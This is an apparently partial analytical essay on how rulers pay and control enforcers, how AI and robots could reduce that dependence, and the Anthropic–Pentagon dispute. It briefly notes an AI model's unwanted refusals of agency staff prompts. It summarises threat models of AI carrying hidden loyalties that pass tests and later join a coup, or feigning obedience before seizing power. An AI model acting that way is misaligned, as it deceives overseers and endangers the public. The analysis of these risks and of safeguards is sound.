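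What such a promise forbids depends on what counts as domestic surveillance. American intelligence agencies collect many of their own citizens' messages without a warrant when they monitor foreigners. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the government does not call this mass domestic surveillance, because the programs don't target Americans. A model could therefore search and summarize those messages without breaking the promise as the government reads it.

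Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including license-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China. They found that many of the features that help authorities abuse such systems were the same in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Among these features were gaps in regulation and human reviewers who did not do the checks the rules required. The comparison can't show how common these problems are, since it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them. The consequences also aren't necessarily as bad in democracies, where someone the police wrongly target usually has a better chance of challenging them in court or in the press.

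### What cheap watching cannot supply

Software can find everyone who attended a meeting, but someone has to decide which of them is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people in a region of ten million adults are planning protests. A program that identifies 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else produces 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. Assigning a team of five to each person flagged would take about half a million people. To narrow the list, officials need another way to tell the organizers from the rest. Past arrests may be a poor guide if the police mostly arrested people they already disliked.

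Watching more people can also make what they say less informative. Schneier on Security describes research by the legal scholar Jon Penney on how people censor themselves and conform when they think they are being watched. This helps a ruler who wants people to stay quiet, but it leaves him with records of what they think is safe to say. Officials also have reasons to mislead him. A local police chief may understate the size of a protest, and a language model that summarizes the chief's reports will repeat the error unless it has another source to compare them with.

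An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Stasi had tens of thousands of employees and informants in the autumn of 1989, but citizens occupied its office in Erfurt that December and stormed its Berlin headquarters in January 1990. Pei thinks China's system works reasonably well while the number of people under watch is small, but could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population to protest or other defiance. That would be about 14 million people, or seven for every uniformed police officer. Even if software identified them all within minutes, the police would still have to be willing to arrest them, and could arrest only a few at a time.

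## What rulers must pay their own enforcers

The people a ruler relies on to make arrests can refuse orders, take bribes to release suspects, or use their weapons to seize power.

If a guard's job is worth 400 more to him than his next best option, and taking a bribe carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal, his expected loss from taking one is 40, so he gains from any larger bribe. Higher pay or closer monitoring raises the bribe needed to tempt him, but whoever monitors him can take bribes too.

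### The price of loyalty

A commander who could seize power needs a better reason to stay loyal. Let q be the chance that his coup succeeds, R what he wins if it does and L what he loses if it fails, all compared with ordinary civilian life. (In the models of supervision, q was the chance of catching a slacker.) He stays loyal if his service is worth at least

qR − (1 − q)L.

Suppose a commander values power at 1,000 and loses 250 if a coup fails. With a 40 percent chance of success, a coup is worth 400 − 150 = 250 to him, so the ruler has to make the commander's job worth at least 250 more than civilian life. The table shows how this premium changes if a ruler relies on fewer commanders with stronger forces.

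| Commanders | Chance that any one could succeed alone | Premium for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 750 | 750 |

Weapons that let fewer soldiers do the same work may therefore save a ruler less than they cut from the payroll. If there are very few commanders, the total the ruler must pay falls again, but the ruler then depends on one or two people.

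Weak commanders can also conspire. If five of the ten could succeed together 60 percent of the time and would share the prize equally, each would expect to gain 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250 = 20. A small premium would be enough to keep them loyal. The need to trust four others not to report him would further discourage each commander from joining.

A ruler can frighten commanders by making L larger, but that fear can also raise the pay they need to stay loyal. Suppose he purges one loyal commander in five on suspicion, and each victim loses 250. A job worth S to those who keep it is then worth 0.8S − 50 on average, so S must be 375 for a commander who needs 250 to stay loyal.

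### When a dangerous enemy keeps the army loyal

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups accounted for more than two thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The usual view is that a serious threat makes coups more likely, because the ruler has to build up the army to meet it.

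McMahon and Slantchev object that a general who seizes power still has to defeat the enemy. In their model, the army has strength k, which is its resources multiplied by its general's competence. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the enemy, which may be foreign or domestic, has a strength of T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of their combined strength. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving a ruler who survives is worth b, and losing is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it works. He stays loyal if

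b × k/(k + T) ≥ k/(k + 1) × k/(k + T) − c.

A stronger enemy makes both serving and ruling less valuable, since either can end in defeat, but the cost of a coup stays the same. Once the enemy is strong enough, a coup isn't worth that cost.

The next table uses the same values as the paper's graphs, where b is 0.25, c is 0.3 and the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler.

| | Enemy of strength 1 | Enemy of strength 4 |
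|---|---|---|
| Army the ruler would want if coups were impossible | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Strongest army that stays loyal | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Army the ruler chooses | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Chance of defeating the enemy | 69% | 50% |

The ruler has to keep the army smaller than he would like when he faces the weaker enemy, but he can give it as much as he wants when he faces the stronger one.

In this model, a ruler faces a coup only if his general knows more than he does about the enemy's strength. If the ruler is almost sure that the enemy has a strength of 4, he builds an army of about 4. If the enemy's strength is really 1, the general expects a payoff of 0.34 from a coup and 0.20 from loyalty, so he attempts a coup. If the ruler is almost sure that the strength is 1 when it is really 4, his army of 2.2 stays loyal but has only a 35 percent chance of winning. The general therefore has a reason to exaggerate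 the threat.

The model predicts that coups will be most common after a long peace, when rulers and generals can most easily disagree about threats, and least common in long wars. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises, but this could also be because an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital. Their examples are mixed. Saddam Hussein loosened his restrictions on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, as the model predicts. But Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion, when the threat was obvious to everyone. The prospect of inheriting the rebellion, which continued after the coup, did not deter the officers.

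### The option of standing aside

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general who loses to the enemy gets nothing. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) points out that an army can also let an uprising win, and that competent armies often survive intact under the next government. In his view, this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, even those unlikely to attempt a coup.

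To add this choice to the earlier example, suppose the commander's job is worth 250, a crackdown on protesters would succeed 80 percent of the time, and he would lose 250 if it failed. Fighting for the ruler is then worth 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 250 = 150. If a government formed by the protesters would imprison him, he does better to fight. If it would keep him in a post worth 200, he does better to stand aside, unless the ruler raises the value of his present job above 312.5.

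McMahon and Slantchev argue that an army's loyalty depends on how strong the enemy is. Paine argues that it also depends on what the enemy would do to the army after winning. Both expect soldiers to fight a powerful revolutionary movement that threatens everyone in the elite. Unlike them, Paine thinks an army may allow a large but moderate uprising to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev expect a ruler to choose the most competent general available and limit his resources, whereas Paine expects rulers to put competence first only when they face a radical threat.

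The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit Paine's account better. The police tried to suppress protests in every country, but armies' responses varied, as Feaver, Brooks and colleagues note in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019). The Tunisian and Egyptian armies let their presidents fall and survived the change. Much of the Syrian army, whose senior officers came largely from the president's religious minority, kept fighting.

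### What the watchers know

Most dictators try to stop opponents before they can organize, which political scientists call preventive repression. A ruler who leaves this to a security agency can't easily judge its work. A quiet year may mean that the agency stopped every plot, that there were no plots, or that its officers are hiding one. An agency that gets more money when it finds more plots also has a reason to invent them.

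Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model two ways in which security agents can exploit their position. They can use political influence to take part of what the ruler gains from power, or they can enrich themselves through corruption that takes nothing directly from him. In the model, the ruler is more likely to stay in power, and both he and the agents are better off, when political influence is the agents' only option, because corruption distorts their incentives to prevent threats. For example, an officer who can extort money from merchants may spend less time looking for plots. If this is right, a ruler who lets enforcers live off bribes gives up some of his own security, though the result comes from theory and not from a comparison of actual agencies.

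Enforcers can also use what they know to avoid carrying out orders. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes officials who know better than the ruler whether their usual methods can control a given protest. An official who doesn't want to suppress a protest can say it was impossible to stop, and the ruler may be unable to prove otherwise.

### Why dictators split their security services

A ruler can reduce the chance of a coup by dividing his enforcers into rival services that watch one another. According to Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Saddam Hussein had four intelligence and security agencies and four separate armed forces, with no agency coordinating them. East Germany, by contrast, gave most of this work to the Stasi.

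Greitens argues that a dictator has to choose between protecting himself from a coup and from the public. He guards against coups by splitting the security services and recruiting from a narrow group that he trusts. This makes the services worse at gathering information about everyone else, so they can't pick out the people who are organizing opposition. It also gives their members reasons to use more violence. A single service that recruits widely gathers more information, and can rely on surveillance and a few well-chosen arrests.

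Her main cases are the Philippines, Taiwan and South Korea. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos had several competing services, and violence increased during his rule. Taiwan put its services under one authority after 1955, and Chile replaced its competing services with a single one in 1977. Violence in both countries was high in the early years of the dictatorship and fell later. The timing supports her argument, but violence may also have fallen because each government had already killed, jailed or exiled many of its opponents.

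A less violent security system can need far more people. Greitens calculates that Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 residents, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines under Marcos and one for every 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. A dictator who splits his security services may therefore have a much smaller payroll, while the public suffers more violence.

Feaver and colleagues, in their discussion of Greitens's book, question whether dictators face such a stark choice. Hosni Mubarak prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades by bargaining with the army rather than splitting it. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe had unified security services and relied on party officials to watch them. Greitens could reply that these rulers had little fear of a coup, but that may be because their methods worked. Security chiefs also bargain over how the ruler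 organizes their services, so he may not get the structure he wanted.

Violence by divided security services can also create the popular threat that the ruler neglected. In March 2011, Syrian security forces brutally mistreated several teenagers in Daraa over anti-government graffiti, and this mistreatment helped set off a mass uprising.

### Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

In May 1989, China's leaders declared martial law in Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. They eventually brought in at least 22 divisions from 13 armies, perhaps 300,000 soldiers. Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. The authorities replaced him, and a court-martial sent him to prison for five years. Soldiers from his army were still among those who shot their way into the city on the night of June 3. Estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred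 to about 2,600.

A division commander also reportedly avoided carrying out the order, keeping his troops on the edge of the city that night and claiming that his radio had failed. But the leaders had sent far more units than they needed, and a refusal stops an order only if others join in or nobody can replace the person who refuses. If each of 13 commanders had a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be about a 75 percent chance that at least one refused and almost no chance that most of them did.

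On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had refused to turn up. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other citizens in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting district head, telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, for instructions. Krenz promised to call back. Before he did, Hackenberg and the local police chief decided to let the march go ahead.

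No order to open fire that evening is known, so Leipzig is mainly a case of officials deciding not to order a crackdown. Their restraint does not prove that the troops would have disobeyed. Slantchev and Matush (2019) argue in *The Authoritarian Wager* that rulers sometimes allow protest even when they have reliable forces that could prevent it.

The Chinese leaders had decided to use force, and they could bring soldiers from other provinces who knew nobody in the city. The officials in Leipzig had no clear instructions, and the demonstrators outnumbered their forces by almost nine to one. The officials also lived in the city and could expect to take much of the blame for a massacre. Soviet troops stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

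### How paying enforcers limits a ruler

The premium for loyalty gives enforcers a share of power. Once the commander in the first example gets 250, the ruler can't cut the premium to 200 without making a coup worthwhile. The ruler may also have to pay more for unpleasant orders. If the commander would need another 100 to accept the danger, guilt or future prosecution that firing on a crowd could bring, the ruler must raise the premium to 350 or not give the order.

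Rulers often pay their enforcers by granting privileges to a whole group. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler can safely give more resources to a general who already does well under the existing order. In South Africa under apartheid, only white soldiers could serve in combat roles. After Burundi's monarchy fell in 1966, only three of the 17 officers on the new ruling council came from the Hutu majority. The rest of the population bears much of the burden of these privileges, but the ruler can't easily abolish them without losing the people who protect him.

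However, enforcers have often obeyed terrible orders without much extra pay or any serious threat. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion received orders to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to take part. Only about a dozen of the roughly 500 men stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot around 1,500 people that day. The cost of guilt in the example can therefore be close to zero, particularly when the victims are people the enforcers have learned to despise or fear.

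Enforcers have more influence over a ruler who needs them to act against their own neighbors or against people who may soon govern them, and much less if they are easy to replace. A plantation overseer could not take over the state, and other white men would have helped put down any revolt he joined. His employer had to worry about neglect, theft and resignation, but did not have to pay him enough to prevent a coup.

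## Automated enforcement and the concentration of power

Unlike a human enforcer, a machine that watches, decides and uses force needs no pay, and it will not refuse orders or try to seize power if it works as its owner intends. A ruler with enough of these machines would need far fewer people to cooperate, so a smaller group could hold power and would gain less from making concessions to everyone else.

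Suppose protesters demand a reform. Using force against them would cost the ruler 60 in pay for his enforcers, and if they refuse, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, he loses another 500. The expected cost of force is 60 + 0.2 × 500 = 160, so he accepts any reform that costs him less than that. If machines do the work for 40 and fail only 2 percent of the time, the expected cost falls to 50. Protesters who are just as numerous and angry can then win less than a third as much.

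### How the argument developed

Early debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, was mostly about war. In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Roff asked how authoritarian rulers would use them at home. Political scientists had explained a leader's survival by how well he rewards a "winning coalition", the supporters who keep him in power. Roff suggested that autonomous weapons linked to facial recognition and phone tracking could frighten the coalition into supporting the ruler, so he would no longer have to reward it. Roff presented this as a hypothetical and conceded that people might eventually rise up against constant terror.

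*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) extends the argument to democracies. Established democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A head of state could get around this by having military AI built to obey him personally, perhaps during a crisis that left little time to argue about illegal orders. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into the software. The executives of a leading AI company would be best placed to do this, since they could have each generation of AI systems pass the loyalty to the next, until it reached the systems that the army buys. Those systems might pass every test and still join a coup later.

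A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to hack an army's robots or secretly build its own military robots. The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the whole army would not have to consist of machines. But those coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene, often because it thought the outcome was settled. Machines might be less likely to stand aside. If most of an automated army had instructions to defend the constitution, a few disloyal units would have to defeat the rest.

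Forethought also considers taxes. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes, and a government that could tax AI companies instead might also become less accountable. It is an open question whether elites would still want human labor by then.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that such a regime could last a very long time. Human supporters change their minds and eventually die, and a ruler has to win over whoever replaces them. He could instead store a copy of a loyal AI model and keep reinstalling it on his machines. This assumes that the copies would stay loyal in untested situations.

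### Which parts of enforcement machines have taken over

Monitoring is the most automated of the four parts of enforcement cost, and Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer people. Software has also begun to select whom to pursue. The police platform IJOP, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, combines records from checkpoints, cameras and phones in China's Xinjiang region and lists people to investigate. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. People still had to find, arrest and guard everyone sent to the camps.

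Israel's Lavender, another of the six systems, does similar work in war. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike. The Israeli army replied that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must check each target independently.

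Punishment is easy to automate when it consists of refusing someone a service. By the end of 2018, a Chinese blacklist of people who had disobeyed court judgments had blocked more than 17 million attempts to buy plane tickets. A booking system can refuse a sale without a guard, but the refusal only punishes people who need what the system sells.

Machines have made it cheaper to hold people in place, but someone still has to bring back those who leave. Killing is easier to automate than arrest, because a robot making an arrest would have to restrain and search a struggling person without badly injuring them. A ruler with only armed drones could threaten to kill people but could not jail them, and killing workers would deprive him of their labor.

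Police and soldiers have mostly used armed robots under remote control. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2022, the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns in the West Bank, above a refugee camp and in the city of Hebron. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, and a soldier decides when to fire. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, which people operated from a distance.

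### A few loyal people watching many operators

The remaining cost is paying and controlling enforcers, and remote control could lower it long before robots can act alone. A reader commenting on Roff's post explains why. A ruler needs fewer remote operators than he would need riot police, and the operators need not be willing to risk their lives. They can work unarmed in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists guard them and digital records show what each one did. The ruler can also expose robots to more danger than officers, which lets him use less violent methods and create fewer martyrs.

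In the following hypothetical example, each operator controls five robots, and each robot replaces one officer. The premium is what the ruler has to pay for loyalty on top of an ordinary wage.

| | Number | Premium for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot police | 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Remote operators | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Armed guards watching the operators | 40 | 500 | 20,000 |

The ruler's spending on loyalty falls from 100,000 to 24,000, although each of the 40 guards now gets ten times as much as a riot officer did. Refusals also matter less. If an operator won't fire on a crowd, a supervisor can give the controls to another operator, whereas an officer who refuses in the street may persuade those beside him to refuse too. Rulers could therefore depend much less on enforcers even while people still made every decision to use force.

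### New people to depend on

A ruler who relies on machines instead of soldiers depends on the people who supply chips, write software and repair the equipment. Chip makers would have less power over him than soldiers had, because soldiers can refuse an order when he gives it, while a chip maker that stops deliveries leaves him with the machines he already owns. If a tenth of the machines still working broke down each year, 59 percent would still work after five years. Engineers who can change the software are more dangerous to him because they might disable or take over all the machines at once, so he would have to watch them as carefully as earlier rulers watched their generals.

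A ruler's opponents could use AI too. Forethought accepts that different groups could keep one another in check if everyone had the most powerful systems, but expects companies and governments to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. Even with the same software, protesters would lack the government's cameras, records and prisons. They might gain more from hacking, because if one company's AI had designed most of an army's machines, a single flaw could let an attacker into many of them.

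Veitch (2025) concludes in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, contrary to Roff, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people with threats and appeals to loyalty, but nobody can jail an AI agent or inspire it to make sacrifices for the nation. Hackers abroad can reach a state's systems. And if AI makes many workers redundant, the state will have more discontented citizens to control.

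Hacking is a serious danger to such a state, and Forethought includes it among the possible routes to a coup. The point about loyalty is less convincing, since a ruler doesn't need machines to feel loyal if they reliably do as he says, and he can retrain or switch off those that don't. The main disagreement is about how reliable they can be. Veitch expects autonomous systems to develop in ways that nobody can predict or correct. Forethought also considers that possibility, and thinks AI that only pretended to obey might help someone seize power and then take it for itself. Neither outcome would restore the protection the public gets from soldiers who can refuse orders.

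### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons as well as surveillance. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's AI model, since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

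In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats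 are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

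The two courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, along with the ban on federal use and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, and had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted a Pentagon official insisting that the company was still a designated risk.

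On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*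 (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

As Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) explained in May, earlier orders in the two courts meant that Anthropic could not enter new defense contracts but could keep its contracts with other agencies. The later rulings left it in much the same position.

### Who should hold the veto

The case for the government is that elected leaders, and officials who answer to them, should decide how to fight wars. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Unwanted refusals had occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic worked with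 the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version.

Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. When it requested a rehearing, the company argued that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

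On that account, Anthropic was claiming a right to stay out of certain uses, without the power to prevent them. This right is easier to defend than a veto over the military, but it restrains the government less. As with the commander who refused to march on Beijing in 1989, others may take the refuser's place, and the Pentagon has agreements with eight AI companies. If each of the eight could supply a system and had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing a given use, all eight would refuse only once in 256 cases. If the threat of punishment cut that chance to 20 percent, all eight would refuse about once in 400,000 cases. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers are likely to notice.

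A real veto would bring a different danger, because a company that could switch off an army's machines could use that power to threaten the government. Forethought counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and voters cannot remove them. The argument for letting suppliers refuse is therefore stronger than the argument for letting them control machines they have already sold.

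### Proposals to keep enforcement divided

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law rather than a particular leader, so that a military robot would refuse an illegal order to close a parliament. But the law may be unclear when such an order is given. If a president and a court disagree about what is legal, the robot has to choose between them, and commanders may not want robots that make such choices. Even perfect obedience to the law would not prevent legal coercion, which has included slave patrols, pass laws and bans on emigration.

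Forethought proposes that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. Auditors may still miss a loyalty if the developer has much better AI than they do or withholds some of this material. An audit also doesn't stop a government from ordering a system that openly obeys one person.

Requiring a person to approve each use of force preserves the chance of refusal only if that person has the time and information to say no. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. Limiting how many decisions one person may make would keep more people involved, although a government at war would be tempted to drop the limit.

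Forethought would also divide command so that no single person could direct enough machines for a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. If three officials had to approve each order, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of approving an illegal one, it would go through less than 1 percent of the time. But a leader who appointed all three could choose people who would all approve it. Requiring several approvals might also delay the response to a real attack.

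Buying military AI from several independent suppliers makes it harder for one company's hidden loyalty to spread through an army, but it also makes a supplier that refuses easier to replace, as the Pentagon's position in 2026 showed. Requiring software from two suppliers to approve each use of force could avoid this tradeoff. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's software would not be enough to authorize force, and either supplier's software could block an illegal order. However, a fault in either could also disable the weapon when the army needed it.

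MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and the production of chip components across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one government or company to gain overwhelming power. The main objection is that wider access could also help people develop weapons or attack computer systems.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some people seize power only when they have an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards might prevent some attempts. It recommends putting them in place before AI can help much with a coup. Soldiers and officials also have more influence over the rules for machines while a government still needs them than they would once machines had replaced them.
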